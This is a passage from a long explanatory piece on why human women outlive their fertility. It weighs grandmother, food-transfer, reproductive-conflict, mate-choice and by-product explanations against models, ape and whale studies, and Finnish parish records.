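Hamilton's formula gives no value to a woman's survival once she can bear no more children. Ronald Lee, a demographer at the University of California, Berkeley, added food to the calculation in *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging* (2003). In Lee's theory, selection on survival at a given age depends on a weighted average of the births a person still has ahead and the food she will still give to others, minus what she will receive. In symbols, selection at age *a* is proportional to

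w × S(a) + (1 − w) × T(a)

S(a) is Hamilton's measure, the share of a lifetime's expected births that still lies ahead. T(a) is the corresponding measure for food, and is proportional to

sum of l(x) × [y(x) − c(x)] over all ages x later than a

where l(x) is again the chance of surviving to age x, y(x) is the food a person of that age produces, and c(x) is the food she eats. It is convenient to scale T so that its highest value is 1.

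The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If parents give their young nothing after birth, w is 1 and the formula reduces to Hamilton's. If parents have found the best balance between having many young and investing in each one, w is 0 and only transfers count. At that balance, a small increase in births gains nothing, because the food an extra child needs would do as much good if given to the other children.

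Consider a woman of 55 with no births left. Suppose for simplicity that people produce the same surplus every year from 20 to 70 and break even afterwards. Suppose also that of every 100 girls born, 45 are alive in an average year between 20 and 55, and 20 in an average year between 55 and 70, which is roughly right for recent foragers. At age 20, the years of surplus still ahead, per 100 girls born, are

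45 × 35 + 20 × 15 = 1,875

At age 55 they are 20 × 15 = 300. T(55) is therefore 300 ÷ 1,875, or 0.16, while S(55) is zero. If w is one half, selection on her survival is

½ × 0 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.08

or about 8 percent of its strength at 20, when both S and T are close to 1. If w is 0 it is 16 percent, and on Hamilton's formula it is nothing at all. Eight percent is weak selection, but it can still remove harmful mutations over many generations.

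By 70 her T has fallen to zero too. If she then eats more than she produces, T becomes negative, and her relatives give her more food than they get from her. Unless she helps in some other way, nothing in the formula favours her living longer.

The theory also explains why death rates fall during childhood. T is zero at birth, because the average person gives away as much food over a lifetime as she receives. It rises as her relatives feed her and peaks when she becomes self-sufficient at 18 to 20, so a death at 15 wastes far more food than a death at one. Hamilton's formula instead implies that death rates should be low and level until maturity, since all of a girl's births are still ahead of her.

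Lee found that the death rates this theory predicts closely match those of the Ache and of Sweden in the 1750s. He considers the match partly a coincidence, since the data on food transfers are poor and older people help in other ways. The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses birth and food transfer data from people who already live long lives.

### Who has to share with whom

Lee then simulated small groups of foragers over 75,000 years, starting with low death rates that were the same at every age. Each individual inherited her mother's genes, with random mutations that affected survival. When the whole population pooled its food, living past the last birth gave no advantage, because a grandmother's death hurt her own grandchildren no more than anyone else. Death rates rose sharply in the forties. When people shared mainly with relatives, survival past the last birth evolved,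 to an extent that depended largely on how likely an older adult was to have an orphaned grandchild.

Very narrow sharing also had a disadvantage. Lee and Carl Boe simulated groups with different sharing customs competing for the same food supply. Families that shared only among the descendants of one living woman averaged 1.8 members and went extinct first. Groups of relatives up to third cousins, which averaged 4.8 members, went extinct next. The winning groups averaged 15 members, and each set of relatives in them kept half its food and pooled the rest. A larger group can feed a child whose mother dies and spread the burden when one family has many small children. But in runs where well-fed children grew into better foragers, the small families won, because a few of them did extremely well and passed the advantage on.

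These results complicate the idea that food sharing caused long life. Sharing has to favour relatives enough for an old woman's work to help her own descendants, even though groups often survive better when they share widely.

### What older people's food is worth in births

Davison and Gurven estimated the value of older people's food for hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, with wild chimpanzees for comparison. In their model, group members pool all the food they produce, and each receives the same fraction of what they need. When the pool falls short, fewer babies are born and more people die. They first set production high enough for the population to grow by 3 percent a year (4 percent for farmers), then reduced it until growth fell to 1 percent, the average for recent hunter-gatherers. At that level of production, they calculated how much the food produced by people of each age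 adds to growth.

Davison and Gurven reduced this benefit to account for relatedness and cooperation. Relatedness, r, measures how closely the producer is related to the people who eat the food. Cooperation, k, is the chance that people who received food when young will give as much when they are older. The researchers then calculated how many extra births would raise growth by as much as the reduced benefit from someone who lives from 50 to 80.

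| Relatedness (r) | Cooperation (k) | Value of food produced after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | about 3 to 5 extra children |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 of a child |

The first row assumes that everyone in the group is as closely related as parent and child and always shares food. Among BaYaka and Agta foragers, relatedness within the clusters that share food is close to 0.2, so the second row is probably more accurate. A woman past menopause gives up no births to provide a gain of less than one child, but that gain would not make up for giving up several births in her forties. The estimate therefore supports food sharing as a reason for long life much better than as a reason for menopause.

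In the model, people over 50 are only 11 percent of the hunter-gatherer population but make almost a quarter of the contribution that comes through food. At 50, hunter-gatherers still have 24 percent of this contribution ahead of them, compared with 2 percent for chimpanzees.

People stop producing surplus food at about 70. Production falls steeply in the sixties among hunter-gatherers and in the seventies among farmers, whose work often depends less on strength and agility. Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, measured who gives food to whom among the Tsimane. According to Lee and Chu's summary, people in their fifties give their children and grandchildren nearly as many calories as people in their thirties and forties do, and they still give a good deal in their sixties. Davison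 and Gurven warn that records for people over 70 are sparse, so the exact age at which surpluses end is uncertain. The records are compatible with the mid-seventies, the estimate Gurven gave Fernandez.

People most commonly die at about 70, and the number of their dependent grandchildren falls steeply after the mid-sixties, as we would expect if selection had kept people alive for as long as they were useful. This is not a strong test, though, because the physical decline that kills people also makes them worse at hunting and digging, so production would fall at around the age when many people die on almost any theory.

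Counting only food may also understate what old people can give. Davison and Gurven worked through an example in which children were taught for ten years from the age of ten and learned twice as fast as a result. When close relatives cooperated fully and teachers lost little by teaching, growth rose from 1 percent a year to between 1.06 and 1.12 percent. The doubling is an assumption, so the example can't show how much teaching was worth in the past. But it shows how someone too frail to dig could still be useful, and that the best teachers are older when teaching takes more time away from foraging.

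### Which change came first

Davison and Gurven also used their model to test each half of the human pattern separately. They first gave chimpanzees the survival and fertility of hunter-gatherers but kept a chimpanzee's way of getting food. Old individuals became common, but they had little surplus to share, so there was little pressure for life to lengthen further. They then gave chimpanzees the food production of hunter-gatherers but kept their short lives. Transfers had more effect in this combination than in any other, because the young needed large surpluses and many who could be saved were dying. Davison and Gurven conclude that difficult foraging could have started the lengthening of life, whereas longer life on its own would not have led to difficult foraging.

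The second experiment requires chimpanzees to pool their food reliably, even though wild chimpanzees gather only about 217 kilocalories an hour, compared with 729 for hunter-gatherers. It also doesn't quite test Hawkes's account, which begins with a change in diet as well. Her account requires children to become independent late, but it doesn't require adults to take decades to reach their peak. Davison and Gurven gave their chimpanzees both traits at once. Their result counts against the idea that long life came before any change in food, but it leaves open whether the children lacked strength or learning.

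### A simulation that needed both grandmothers and experience

Carla Aimé and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause*. Each simulated individual had a small neural network that used 14 facts about her body and children to divide her resources among 11 uses, such as growth, survival, a new birth and care for each child. Daughters inherited the network with occasional mutations. The simulation had no preset age for fertility to end, no preset rise in the danger of late births and no fixed lifespan.

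In Aimé and colleagues' model, an individual's ability to get food depended on her body and her cognitive capital. Because skills accumulated, investment in the brain early in life still helped her later. They then searched for the environment that produced the longest life after the last birth, and repeated the search with parts of the model removed.

| Version of the model | Time lived after the last birth |
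|---|---|
| Full model | 21.9 |
| No care for children who have had young of their own | 1.6 |
| No delayed benefit from investing in the brain | 2.1 |

Ages here are in simulation steps, not years. In a typical life under the full model, a female first gave birth at 18 and again at 28, became a grandmother at 32 and died at 47. She had no more young after her first grandchild was born. When Aimé and colleagues made mothers have one more birth at this point, that last child had a 23 percent chance of surviving to reproduce, compared with 48 percent for its siblings. Within five generations, lines that continued to have the extra birth had become rarer than the rest.

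The search was for the longest possible post-reproductive life, so the figure of 21.9 isn't evidence that such lives were likely to evolve. The two failures are more informative, because even the most favourable environment couldn't make up for the missing part. Still, "required" applies only to this model, since Kim's simulations produced long lives with grandmothers and no learning. Aimé's model also has only one sex, so it can't test whether men's food mattered.

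### The midlife shortage

Hagen's 2026 simulation models how much food a family produces and eats. A couple starts having children when the woman is 20 and has one every three or four years until she reaches an age set in the model. The children eat according to their age and size, produce more food as they grow, and leave home at 20. Family members die at rates close to those of recent hunter-gatherers. Hagen ran the model with 7,776 combinations of settings for skill, strength, production and births. With a birth every three years, the averages were as follows.

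| Age at last birth | Children born | Average daily energy balance (kilocalories) | Mother's age when the family moves into surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | +225 | 36 |
| 38 | 6.1 | −40 | 45 |
| 50 | 8.8 | −332 | 57 |
| 60 | 10.3 | −503 | 68 |

Young families soon have more small children than they can feed. If the mother has her last child at 38, close to the typical age among hunter-gatherers, the older children increasingly feed themselves, and the family produces a food surplus again when she is about 45. She and her husband can then help a grown child whose own family is short of food. If she keeps having children until 50 or 60, the couple are still feeding their own young children when their grown children need help. Spacing births four years apart eases the shortage, but a last birth at 50 still leaves an average deficit of 78 kilocalories a day.

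On average, children produced about 60 percent of the energy they used, and without their work the population ran short at all but the highest levels of adult production. Families supported themselves without outside help in 64 percent of the runs when a couple at peak production produced enough for 3.3 adults, like the Nukak, the most productive hunter-gatherers in the comparison. At the Hadza level of 3.1, that share fell to 5 percent, and at 3 or below it was zero.

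Hagen's simulation is good evidence that people could not combine closely spaced births, long childhoods and births into old age if they produced only as much food as recent foragers do. It doesn't show that selection would make any particular woman stop having children. If other people fed her extra children, she might leave more descendants by continuing to have them, even while the group went short of food. Hagen acknowledges that the model leaves out such conflicts, and that it can't be used to choose between Kaplan's and Hawkes's explanations because it doesn't specify who feeds whom. The simulated families also never respond to hunger by working harder or waiting longer between births, which would make late births easier to support.

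### Models made of identical relatives

Transfers are central to all these arguments, but few models had compared the life histories that evolve with and without them. Avila and Lehmann (2026) did so within a single mathematical framework in *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules*. In one version, individuals must produce exactly as much energy as they use at every age. In the other, production and use need only balance over an average lifetime, so the young can use more than they produce and older relatives cover the difference. For each version, Avila and Lehmann looked for the way of dividing energy among growth, survival and reproduction that leaves more descendants than any alternative, so that no mutant could displace it.

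Avila and Lehmann applied this to humans using an earlier model by Kaplan and the economist Arthur Robson. With transfers, individuals grew for longer while living on other people's food, built up more embodied capital, produced more over their lifetimes and lived longer, including after their last birth. The same changes appeared when they limited how much energy a body of a given size could use. At least in principle, food sharing among relatives can produce both long childhoods and long lives, so the two don't need separate causes.

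They also point out an assumption that they say is "rarely stated explicitly". In models of this type, including Lee's 2003 model and Kaplan and Robson's, the people who share food are clones, with a relatedness of one. This keeps the mathematics manageable, because all the food a person gives away then goes to people with the same genes.

The assumption also overstates the genetic benefit of helping. A real woman needs two extra grandchildren to replace one child of her own, but a clone needs only one, because her children and grandchildren are genetically identical to her. In Davison and Gurven's model, reducing relatedness from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the value of an older person's food by 60 percent, before any allowance for people who fail to share. The general result probably still holds, since even distant relatives have some genetic value, but the clone models can't reliably estimate how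 strong the selection was or how long people should live. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* describes one way to include relatives of different ages, by converting all the help and harm between them into equivalent numbers of genetic offspring.

Clones also have no genetic reason to compete with one another. The interests of a real mother and daughter can differ over who eats and who has the next baby, and a daughter-in-law usually shares no recent ancestor with the older woman whose food she needs. Some biologists think these conflicts, rather than the benefits of helping, explain why women stop having children, and a model of clones leaves them out.

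## Explanations that do not rest on grandmothers' help

Several biologists have tried to explain menopause without assuming that grandmothers helped much. Most of their proposals are about why women stop having babies, so they could be right even if grandmothers' help lengthened human life. According to the proposals that compete directly with Hawkes's, long life came from selection on old fathers or arose without any selection on old people.

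### Protecting the children already born

In 1957 Williams suggested that a late birth endangers the children a woman already has, an idea now called the mother hypothesis. Genetic relatedness favors this idea more than grandmothering, because a woman's children carry half her genes and her grandchildren only a quarter, so saving one child is enough to make up for forgoing another.

The trouble is the size of the danger. Lahdenperä, Gillespie and colleagues (2012), in *Severe intergenerational reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause*, used parish records of pre-industrial Finns, among whom 54 percent of children lived to reproduce. Take a woman with three young children who will all die if she does, and will all survive if she doesn't. If p is the chance that another birth kills both her and the baby, she does better to stop when

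3p > 0.54 × (1 − p)

so p has to be above about 15 percent, even on these extreme assumptions. In populations without modern medicine the risk seldom exceeds 3 percent before menopause.

More careful calculations have the same problem. Lahdenperä and colleagues count Alan Rogers's 1993 analysis among several that largely failed to explain why fertility ends near 50, whether by the danger of late births, grandmothers' help or both. In 2001, Daryl Shanley and Thomas Kirkwood modelled how mothers and grandmothers affect children's survival. A 2007 model by Shanley and colleagues came closer. With large benefits from grandmothers and large risks in childbirth, selection favoured an end to fertility at 55 to 60. But in that model, a birth after 54 almost guaranteed the mother's death. It also measured success by population growth, which overstates how much a grandchild helps to pass on a grandmother's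 genes.

Nobody knows how dangerous a natural birth at 60 would be. Lahdenperä and colleagues extrapolated from younger Finnish women and estimated a risk of only 2.4 percent at age 70, which is hard to believe. They concede that the risk might climb steeply in late life, perhaps because selection had already stopped women from having children at those ages. But when they put Shanley's extreme risks into their own model, their conclusions barely changed.

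Kuhle proposed a related explanation in 2007: husbands often died before their wives or left them, and the wives then couldn't feed a newborn. In Hagen's simulation, only one partner in an average same-age couple is still alive by 54. That survivor has about one older child to look after if the last birth came at 38, but about three if births continue to 60, and they might be as young as two, five and eight. This is a good argument against having babies at 60 but a weaker one against having them at 45.

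### Competition between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law

In 2008, Cant, who doubts that grandmothers' help could make up for lost births, and Rufus Johnstone of the University of Cambridge proposed another reason for women to stop having children. Babies in one household share food and helpers, so each new birth leaves less for the other children. According to Scientific American, younger females in most species that raise young cooperatively hold back and help older ones breed, whereas in humans the older females hold back and help the younger ones.

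Johnstone and Cant, in *Primer*, trace the difference to which sex leaves home. Suppose that women join their husband's group at marriage:

1. A bride arrives with no relatives in the group. Her own children are the first.
2. Her daughters leave when they grow up. Her sons stay and bring in wives of their own.
3. By her forties she lives among sons and grandchildren, so her average relatedness to the group has risen.
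4. Her son's new wife, meanwhile, is where she herself was 25 years earlier.

If a woman and her mother-in-law both have babies, each has a relatedness of a half to her own baby. The older woman also has a relatedness of a quarter to her son's baby, but the younger woman is unrelated to her mother-in-law's baby. So only the older woman loses something when her baby takes food from the other one. If men moved at marriage instead of women, the two competitors would be mother and daughter. The daughter would be as closely related to a full sibling as to her own child, so she would have more reason than her mother to give way.

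Lahdenperä and colleagues tested this with the Finnish records of 653 women, their 4,703 children and more than 9,000 grandchildren. When a woman and her daughter-in-law had children within two years of each other, survival to age 15 fell by 50 percent for the older woman's child and by 66 percent for the younger woman's. Survival did not fall significantly when the two women were mother and daughter.

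These numbers are enough to work out what each woman should do. Count a baby born without competition as 1. If both in-laws give birth, the older woman's genetic return is

½ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.34 = 0.335

If the older woman holds back, the result is ¼ × 1, or 0.25, so she still does better by having the baby. But if she has two daughters-in-law with infants, and her baby harms both infants equally, having it gives her 0.42 and holding back gives her 0.50. A daughter-in-law gets ½ × 0.34, or 0.17, by breeding alongside her and nothing by giving way. The younger woman wins because only the older woman ever has a reason to stop.

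Lahdenperä and colleagues did a much fuller calculation, which included grandmothers' help and deaths in childbirth. The table shows how a woman's inclusive fitness changes when women's average age at last birth rises by five years.

| Last birth moves | Without competition between in-laws | With it |
|---|---|---|
| from 36 to 41 | +30% | +27% |
| from 41 to 46 | +14% | +9% |
| from 46 to 51 | +7% | +1% |
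| beyond 51 | +2% to +4% per step | falls of up to 4% |

Selection turns against later births only with competition, and it does so at about the age of menopause. But in this, the best human test of the conflict hypothesis, the loss of grandmothers' help mattered almost as much as competition. For the step from age 41 to 46, competition accounted for about 51 percent of the reduction in the benefit of later births, the loss of grandmothers' help for 43 percent, and deaths in childbirth for 2 percent.

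Another reason for caution is that overlapping births were so rare that each comparison rests on between 12 and 32 children. Also, when the researchers swapped the survival effects between the two marriage systems, the disadvantage of late births depended on those effects rather than on relatedness. Relatedness may still explain why in-laws compete harder, but the Finnish data can't show that. According to Page and colleagues, Mace and Alvergne found that in rural Gambia, older women whose daughters were also having babies had longer gaps between births and were less likely to have another child. So mothers may give way to daughters too, although this is where the theory makes it least likely.

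Researchers also do not know which sex usually left the group they were born in among early humans. In the other great apes, females usually leave. Johnstone and Cant acknowledge that the genetic evidence for ancestral humans is contradictory and that both sexes commonly move among living foragers. Their explanation requires only that women left more often than men, but the direction of that difference matters a great deal.

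The timing of human births seems to have evolved to avoid overlap between generations. National Geographic's *Did conflict between old and young women drive origin of menopause?* describes how forager mothers stop being fertile at about the time their daughters mature, a separation unlike anything in other primates. A woman who has her first child at 20, and whose daughter does the same, becomes a grandmother at 40, close to the forager age at last birth. But Hawkes explains the same timing differently. In her view, humans kept an ape's age at last birth and started having children later.

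Lahdenperä and colleagues also speculate that menopause might have signalled that an older woman would have no more babies, making her family more willing to keep her. This would have been valuable to her if eviction meant death. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason for tolerating an old mother that depends as much on her being harmless as on her being useful.

### Old fathers and young wives

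Men can keep having children long after women of the same age have stopped. Genes that keep a 65-year-old man alive will mostly keep a 65-year-old woman alive too, so selection on old fathers could lengthen women's lives as a side effect. Tuljapurkar and colleagues showed that this works in a two-sex mathematical model. Morton, Stone and Singh (2013), in *Mate Choice and the Origin of Menopause*, got the same result from a simulation. Old men's fertility kept harmful late-acting mutations rare when adults of any age could mate, but most of those mutations spread to everyone when only the young mated.

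Old men's continued fertility is a serious alternative to grandmothers' help as an explanation of long life. When Hawkes and colleagues reran Kachel's simulation, fertile old men also lengthened lives a great deal. In the main reply, Kaplan's group argues that most men in forager societies stop having children when their wives do. If so, few men in their sixties were fathering children, and selection on them was weak. The answer probably depends on how many old men took younger wives, which must have varied.

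Old fathers don't explain why women's fertility ends, so Morton and colleagues tried a second simulation in which women initially stayed fertile for life. They gave 1,000 males and 1,000 females mutations that reduced fertility in one sex from a particular age, and ran the simulation for 50,000 steps of five years. When mating ignored age, mutations that reduced women's fertility from age 35 to 40 stayed at a frequency of about 10 percent. When men mated only with younger women, the same mutations reached 100 percent. The equivalent mutations in men stayed at about 10 percent either way.

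The logic is sound, since selection can't preserve an ability that nobody uses. But the theory doesn't explain why men would ignore older women who could still have babies. A preference for younger women makes sense once fertility has begun to fall with age, but this theory requires the preference to come before the decline. Takahashi, Singh and Stone (2017) themselves point out in *A Theory for the Origin of Human Menopause* that male chimpanzees prefer older females.

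Takahashi and colleagues also see a problem with timing. The mutations would need tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of years to build up, and people may not have been living to old age for that long. They propose that men's preference changed while lives were still short. The mutations then built up with no visible effect until lives lengthened, and only after that did infertile women start helping with grandchildren. But if few women reached 45 when lives were short, selection on fertility at that age was already weak, and men's preference would hardly have been needed to weaken it further.

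### Long life as a by-product

The by-product accounts rest on that last point. The crudest version says that menopause appeared when medicine and sanitation let women live past the age at which their ovaries stop working. The forager death records described earlier rule this out, and Chapman observes that it also can't explain menopause in whales.

A better version of this explanation is based on the supply of eggs. Girls are born with several hundred thousand follicles, the structures in the ovary that can each release an egg, and by age 40 only about 3 percent remain. If ancestral females rarely lived past 45, selection would not have favored a supply that lasted longer. A gene that improved fertility at 20 would have spread even if it used up the eggs by 50. Then, for some reason, fewer adults died young, and women began to outlive their supply of eggs.

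The usual objection is that selection should have extended fertility once women were living longer. Selection could have acted on the age at menopause, because estimates of its heritability run from 30 to 85 percent. Fertility has been extended in other mammals, such as elephants. Hagen cites a comparison across mammals that predicts last births at about age 60 for a species with a maximum lifespan of 100 years.

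So menopause can be a by-product of longer lives only if people began living long recently or something else prevented late births. Anyone who holds this view must also explain why women's bodies stay so strong in their sixties if selection didn't favor it. Hawkes agrees that women's fertility ends when it does because it ended at that age in apes, but uses grandmothers' help to explain why women stay strong afterward. The two views disagree about survival, and apes are the best place to look for an answer.

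### Chimpanzees that outlive their fertility

Wood, Negrey and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic and hormonal evidence for menopause in wild chimpanzees*, found a community where females outlive their fertility. This complicates the ape evidence, because wild chimpanzees had hardly ever been found to do so. They analysed 21 years of records on 185 females at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. As in other chimpanzee communities, fertility fell after 30 and no female gave birth after 50, but 16 females lived past 50. Of the 34 who reached 40, 11 became post-reproductive, meaning that they went at least 7.9 years without another birth.

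Wood and colleagues used the same measure as Pang, the post-reproductive share of adult female years. They divided the years that an average newborn female can expect to live after the age by which 95 percent of lifetime fertility is complete by the years she can expect after the age by which 5 percent is. At Ngogo those ages were 47 and 14, which gives

4.88 ÷ 24.97 = 0.195

The table compares this with the figures for other populations. The killer whale value is higher than the one Pang used, and the Ngogo value is just below Pang's threshold of 0.20.

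| Population | Post-reproductive share of adult female years |
|---|---|
| Hadza foragers | 0.443 |
| Killer whales | 0.309 |
| Enslaved people on plantations in Trinidad | 0.302 |
| Short-finned pilot whales | 0.260 |
| Ngogo chimpanzees | 0.195 |
| Bwindi mountain gorillas | 0.10 |
| Another wild chimpanzee population | 0.022 |

Hormone levels show that the Ngogo females had not stopped reproducing merely by chance. Wood and colleagues tested 560 urine samples from 66 females. Two hormones were more than five times as high in post-reproductive females as in the others. Both rise in women at menopause, because the brain is signalling to ovaries that no longer respond. In an earlier, smaller set of samples, the one hormone measured was only 1.8 times as high in post-reproductive females. The researchers had to estimate the ages of the oldest animals, but the result held when they simulated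 errors in those estimates.

Grandmothering is a poor explanation for this. Female chimpanzees usually leave their birth group at adolescence, so an old female seldom lives near her daughters or their young. Her sons stay, but there is no evidence that she helps them to breed, and because females mate with many males, she probably can't tell which infants are her sons'.

Long life after fertility among the Ngogo chimpanzees may just be a by-product of very good conditions. Hunters had killed off the leopards by the 1960s, fruit is plentiful, and the community eats a lot of meat and took over neighbouring land in 2010. Each female was leaving about two daughters, a rate that no population can sustain for long. Alternatively, chimpanzees may have lived this long in many places until logging and human diseases shortened their lives. A human virus killed 12 percent of the Ngogo community in early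 2017, after the study period. Populations of six other primate species have grown about as fast as Ngogo's without any substantial post-reproductive life, so good conditions don't always produce it.

The Ngogo chimpanzee study changes the grandmother hypothesis but does not refute it. It strengthens Hawkes's claim that women's fertility ends at about the age it always did. This is awkward for Kaplan's group because one of the study's co-authors is Melissa Emery Thompson, whose work on healthy chimpanzees they used to argue that menopause evolved in humans. The study also removes a difficulty in explaining how grandmothering began, because some females in the common ancestor may already have outlived their fertility when conditions were good.

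On the other hand, if a fifth of adult life can be post-reproductive without any help from grandmothers, their help is needed to explain only the difference between 0.195 and 0.443. That difference is still large, and comfortable living conditions don't account for it. Enslaved women in Trinidad lived under appalling conditions and still had a share about one and a half times that of the Ngogo chimpanzees.

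Reproductive conflict should explain menopause in chimpanzees better than grandmothering does, since females move to new communities and males stay. White, Lukas and colleagues (2025) tested this with genetic data from Ngogo in *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees*. A female's average relatedness to the males in her community rose from 0.014 at age 13 to 0.028 at 65. Within the smaller subgroups that spend time together, it rose from 0.018 to 0.037, although the uncertainty range included no rise. When they put the subgroup values into Johnstone and Cant's equations, selection switched from favouring births to favouring restraint at about age 40, close to when fertility declines.

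This is less convincing than it sounds. A relatedness of 0.037 is about that of second cousins, and the result that fits the hypothesis depends on an assumed number. For the whole community, the equations favoured restraint at every age, so there was no switch. White and colleagues think the subgroups differ from the community mainly in how many females leave, but they had no measurements of this for the subgroups and assumed 90 percent. The community has since split, which gives some support to their view that smaller groups are the natural unit.

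### Gorillas and whales

Gorillas are a harder test for both hypotheses. *Post-reproductive lifespan in wild mountain gorillas* (Smit and Robbins, 2025) uses more than thirty years of records from Bwindi in Uganda. Seven of 25 females had lived at least ten years past their last birth, and the post-reproductive share was 0.10. Smit and Robbins had no hormone samples from these females, so they can't distinguish menopause from other causes of infertility. But the seven had not been seen mating for an average of 7.4 years before they left the study.

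Both sexes of gorilla usually leave home, and females often move again later. An old female therefore has few grandchildren nearby to help and few relatives to avoid competing with. Smit and Robbins think the mother hypothesis fits better, because gorilla mothers support even their adult offspring. It is at least as plausible that life after fertility is a by-product of safer conditions, since Bwindi has no leopards. Vets sometimes treat the gorillas there, but none of the seven females had needed treatment. The sample is small, but the evidence from the two apes together makes it hard to argue that useful grandmothers are necessary for any life after fertility.

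They aren't sufficient either. Chapman gives the example of lions, whose grandmothers nurse their daughters' cubs but have to keep breeding to have milk.

Toothed whales come closest to humans in how long females can live after they stop breeding. Female killer whales usually stop breeding in their late thirties or early forties and can live into their seventies or eighties. Short-finned pilot whales, narwhals and belugas also live well past their last births. According to Chapman, a 2024 comparison by Ellis and colleagues found that these species stay fertile for about as long as other toothed whales of their size but live far longer. Ashworth reports in *Going through the menopause helps whales become long-lived grandparents* that their lifespan may have doubled. This fits Hawkes's view that lifespan lengthened better than the view that fertility was cut short.

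Sear (2024) urges caution about these comparisons. Researchers estimated whales' lifespans from the ages of dead animals, many killed by fishing, and judged fertility by inspecting their ovaries. The samples can be small, and human activity has changed the populations they come from.

Researchers can test the conflict hypothesis in killer whales because they have followed known families for over 40 years. Neither sex leaves its family group, and females mate with males from outside it. A young female's father therefore lives in another group, and she gains close male relatives as her own sons grow up and stay with her. Croft, Johnstone and colleagues (2017), in *Reproductive Conflict and the Evolution of Menopause in Killer Whales*, confirmed that females' relatedness to their group rises with age. They also found that when mothers and daughters breed at the same time, the mothers' calves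 are more likely to die than the daughters' calves. The conflict hypothesis predicts this difference without assuming that grandmothers help.

But old killer whales do help. They lead the group, which matters most when food is scarce, and White and colleagues cite evidence that they improve the survival of their offspring and grand-offspring. The whale evidence therefore supports the same combined explanation as the Finnish records, in which helping favors a long life and competition keeps the fertile years from lengthening with it.

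All the help reported in these whale studies goes from old to young, and none of the studies reports younger whales feeding an old female or tending her when she is weak. Killer whales have long-lived mothers, useful grandmothers, and sons and daughters who stay in their mother's group for life, but as far as anyone has shown, these conditions have not been enough to produce care for ageing parents.

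## Whether grandmothers keep their grandchildren alive

If help from older women lengthened human life, women who lived longer must have ended up with more grandchildren. Hawkes's observations of the Hadza cover children's weight, not their survival. Studying survival requires records on hundreds or thousands of children, and few forager groups are that large. Most of the evidence therefore comes from farming villages where clergymen or clerks recorded births and deaths before modern medicine arrived.

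### Two more grandchildren per decade

*Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women* (Lahdenperä, Lummaa and Helle, 2004) traced 537 Finnish women born between 1702 and 1823 and 3,290 women born in the Saguenay region of Quebec between 1850 and 1879. In both countries, women who lived past menopause had about two more grandchildren for every extra ten years they lived. The number of children a woman had was not linked to how long she lived after 50, so the longer-lived women did not have more grandchildren simply because they had more children.

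Genetically, that is equivalent to one child of her own. The Finnish women had an average of 6.8 children between the ages of 25 and 39, or about one every 2.4 years, so another fertile decade at that pace would have produced four. Even if late births came half as often, a woman would lose more by stopping childbearing than she gained by helping. A woman of 60 has no births to lose, so the parish records support grandmothers' help as a reason for long life but not for menopause. Lahdenperä and colleagues draw the same distinction.

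The gain of two grandchildren was the same in both countries, but it was a larger selective advantage in Finland, because selection depends on how well a woman does compared with others in her population. The Finnish women averaged 11 grandchildren, so two more was a gain of nearly a fifth. The Canadian women averaged 38, so two more was a gain of about 5 percent.

The Finnish records show where the extra grandchildren came from. Sons and daughters whose mothers were still alive started their families 2.4 years earlier, had their first few babies closer together and raised more children to the age of 15. Their children were also more likely to survive to adulthood, by 12 percent if the grandmother was under 60 when the child was born but only 3 percent if she was older. A living grandmother made no difference to survival before the age of two, when most children were still nursing, but improved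 it both between two and five and between five and 15.

### Toddlers, infants and frail grandmothers

Chapman, Pettay and colleagues later looked more closely at the grandmother's age in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women* (2019). They used records of 5,815 children from eight Finnish parishes between 1731 and 1895. Nearly a third of children in this population died before age five. For each year of a child's life, the researchers noted whether each grandmother was alive and living in the same parish, and how old she was. They left out children who had a living grandmother in another parish.

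Between the ages of two and five, children whose maternal grandmother was alive and aged 50 to 75 had 29.5 percent higher odds of surviving each year (uncertainty range 7 to 57 percent) than those whose maternal grandmother was dead. The chance of surviving rises by much less than the odds. For example, if 5 percent of toddlers died each year without a maternal grandmother, 3.9 percent would die with her alive. Over three years, she would prevent about three deaths for every 100 toddlers, or an average of 0.3 deaths among ten grandchildren.

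That is far less than two extra grandchildren per decade. If both estimates are about right, most of the gain in the earlier study came from additional births rather than prevented deaths. This fits Hawkes's version of the hypothesis, which centers on daughters' higher fertility. But the popular version, in which a grandmother saves children who would have died, would describe only the smaller part of what Finnish grandmothers did.

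Very old paternal grandmothers had the opposite effect. When the father's mother was over 75, an infant's odds of surviving each year were 37 percent lower than if she was dead. If 10 percent of infants would otherwise die in a year, this would raise the figure to 15 percent. Chapman and colleagues connect this to living arrangements. The eldest son typically inherited the farm, so an old woman usually lived with her son's family and competed with his children for food and attention. The infant's mother might also have been under more strain during pregnancy.

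They found no significant harm from maternal grandmothers over 75, and so treat the harm as particular to the father's side. But the two estimates are close. The odds of survival were 0.63 times the normal level with an old paternal grandmother and 0.69 times with an old maternal one, and the second estimate was less certain. These data can't establish that the harm came from living with the son's family. A very old woman who lived near her daughter might have needed almost as much help as one who lived with her son.

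Church registers rarely describe health, so Chapman and colleagues used the time a grandmother had left to live to estimate hers. Infants were less likely to survive when their father's mother was within a year of her death. Mothers' mothers improved toddlers' survival only if they had at least three years left to live. Infection from the dying grandmother explains few of the infant deaths, because only seven grandchildren died of the same cause as their grandmother around the time of her death. A failed harvest is harder to rule out, since hunger could have weakened both an old woman and a baby in the same house. The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of age from those of approaching death.

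A grandmother runs out of opportunities to help at about the same age as she loses the ability. Women in these parishes gained grandchildren fastest in their early sixties and had most of them by 75. By 70, their yearly risk of death was three times what it had been at 50.

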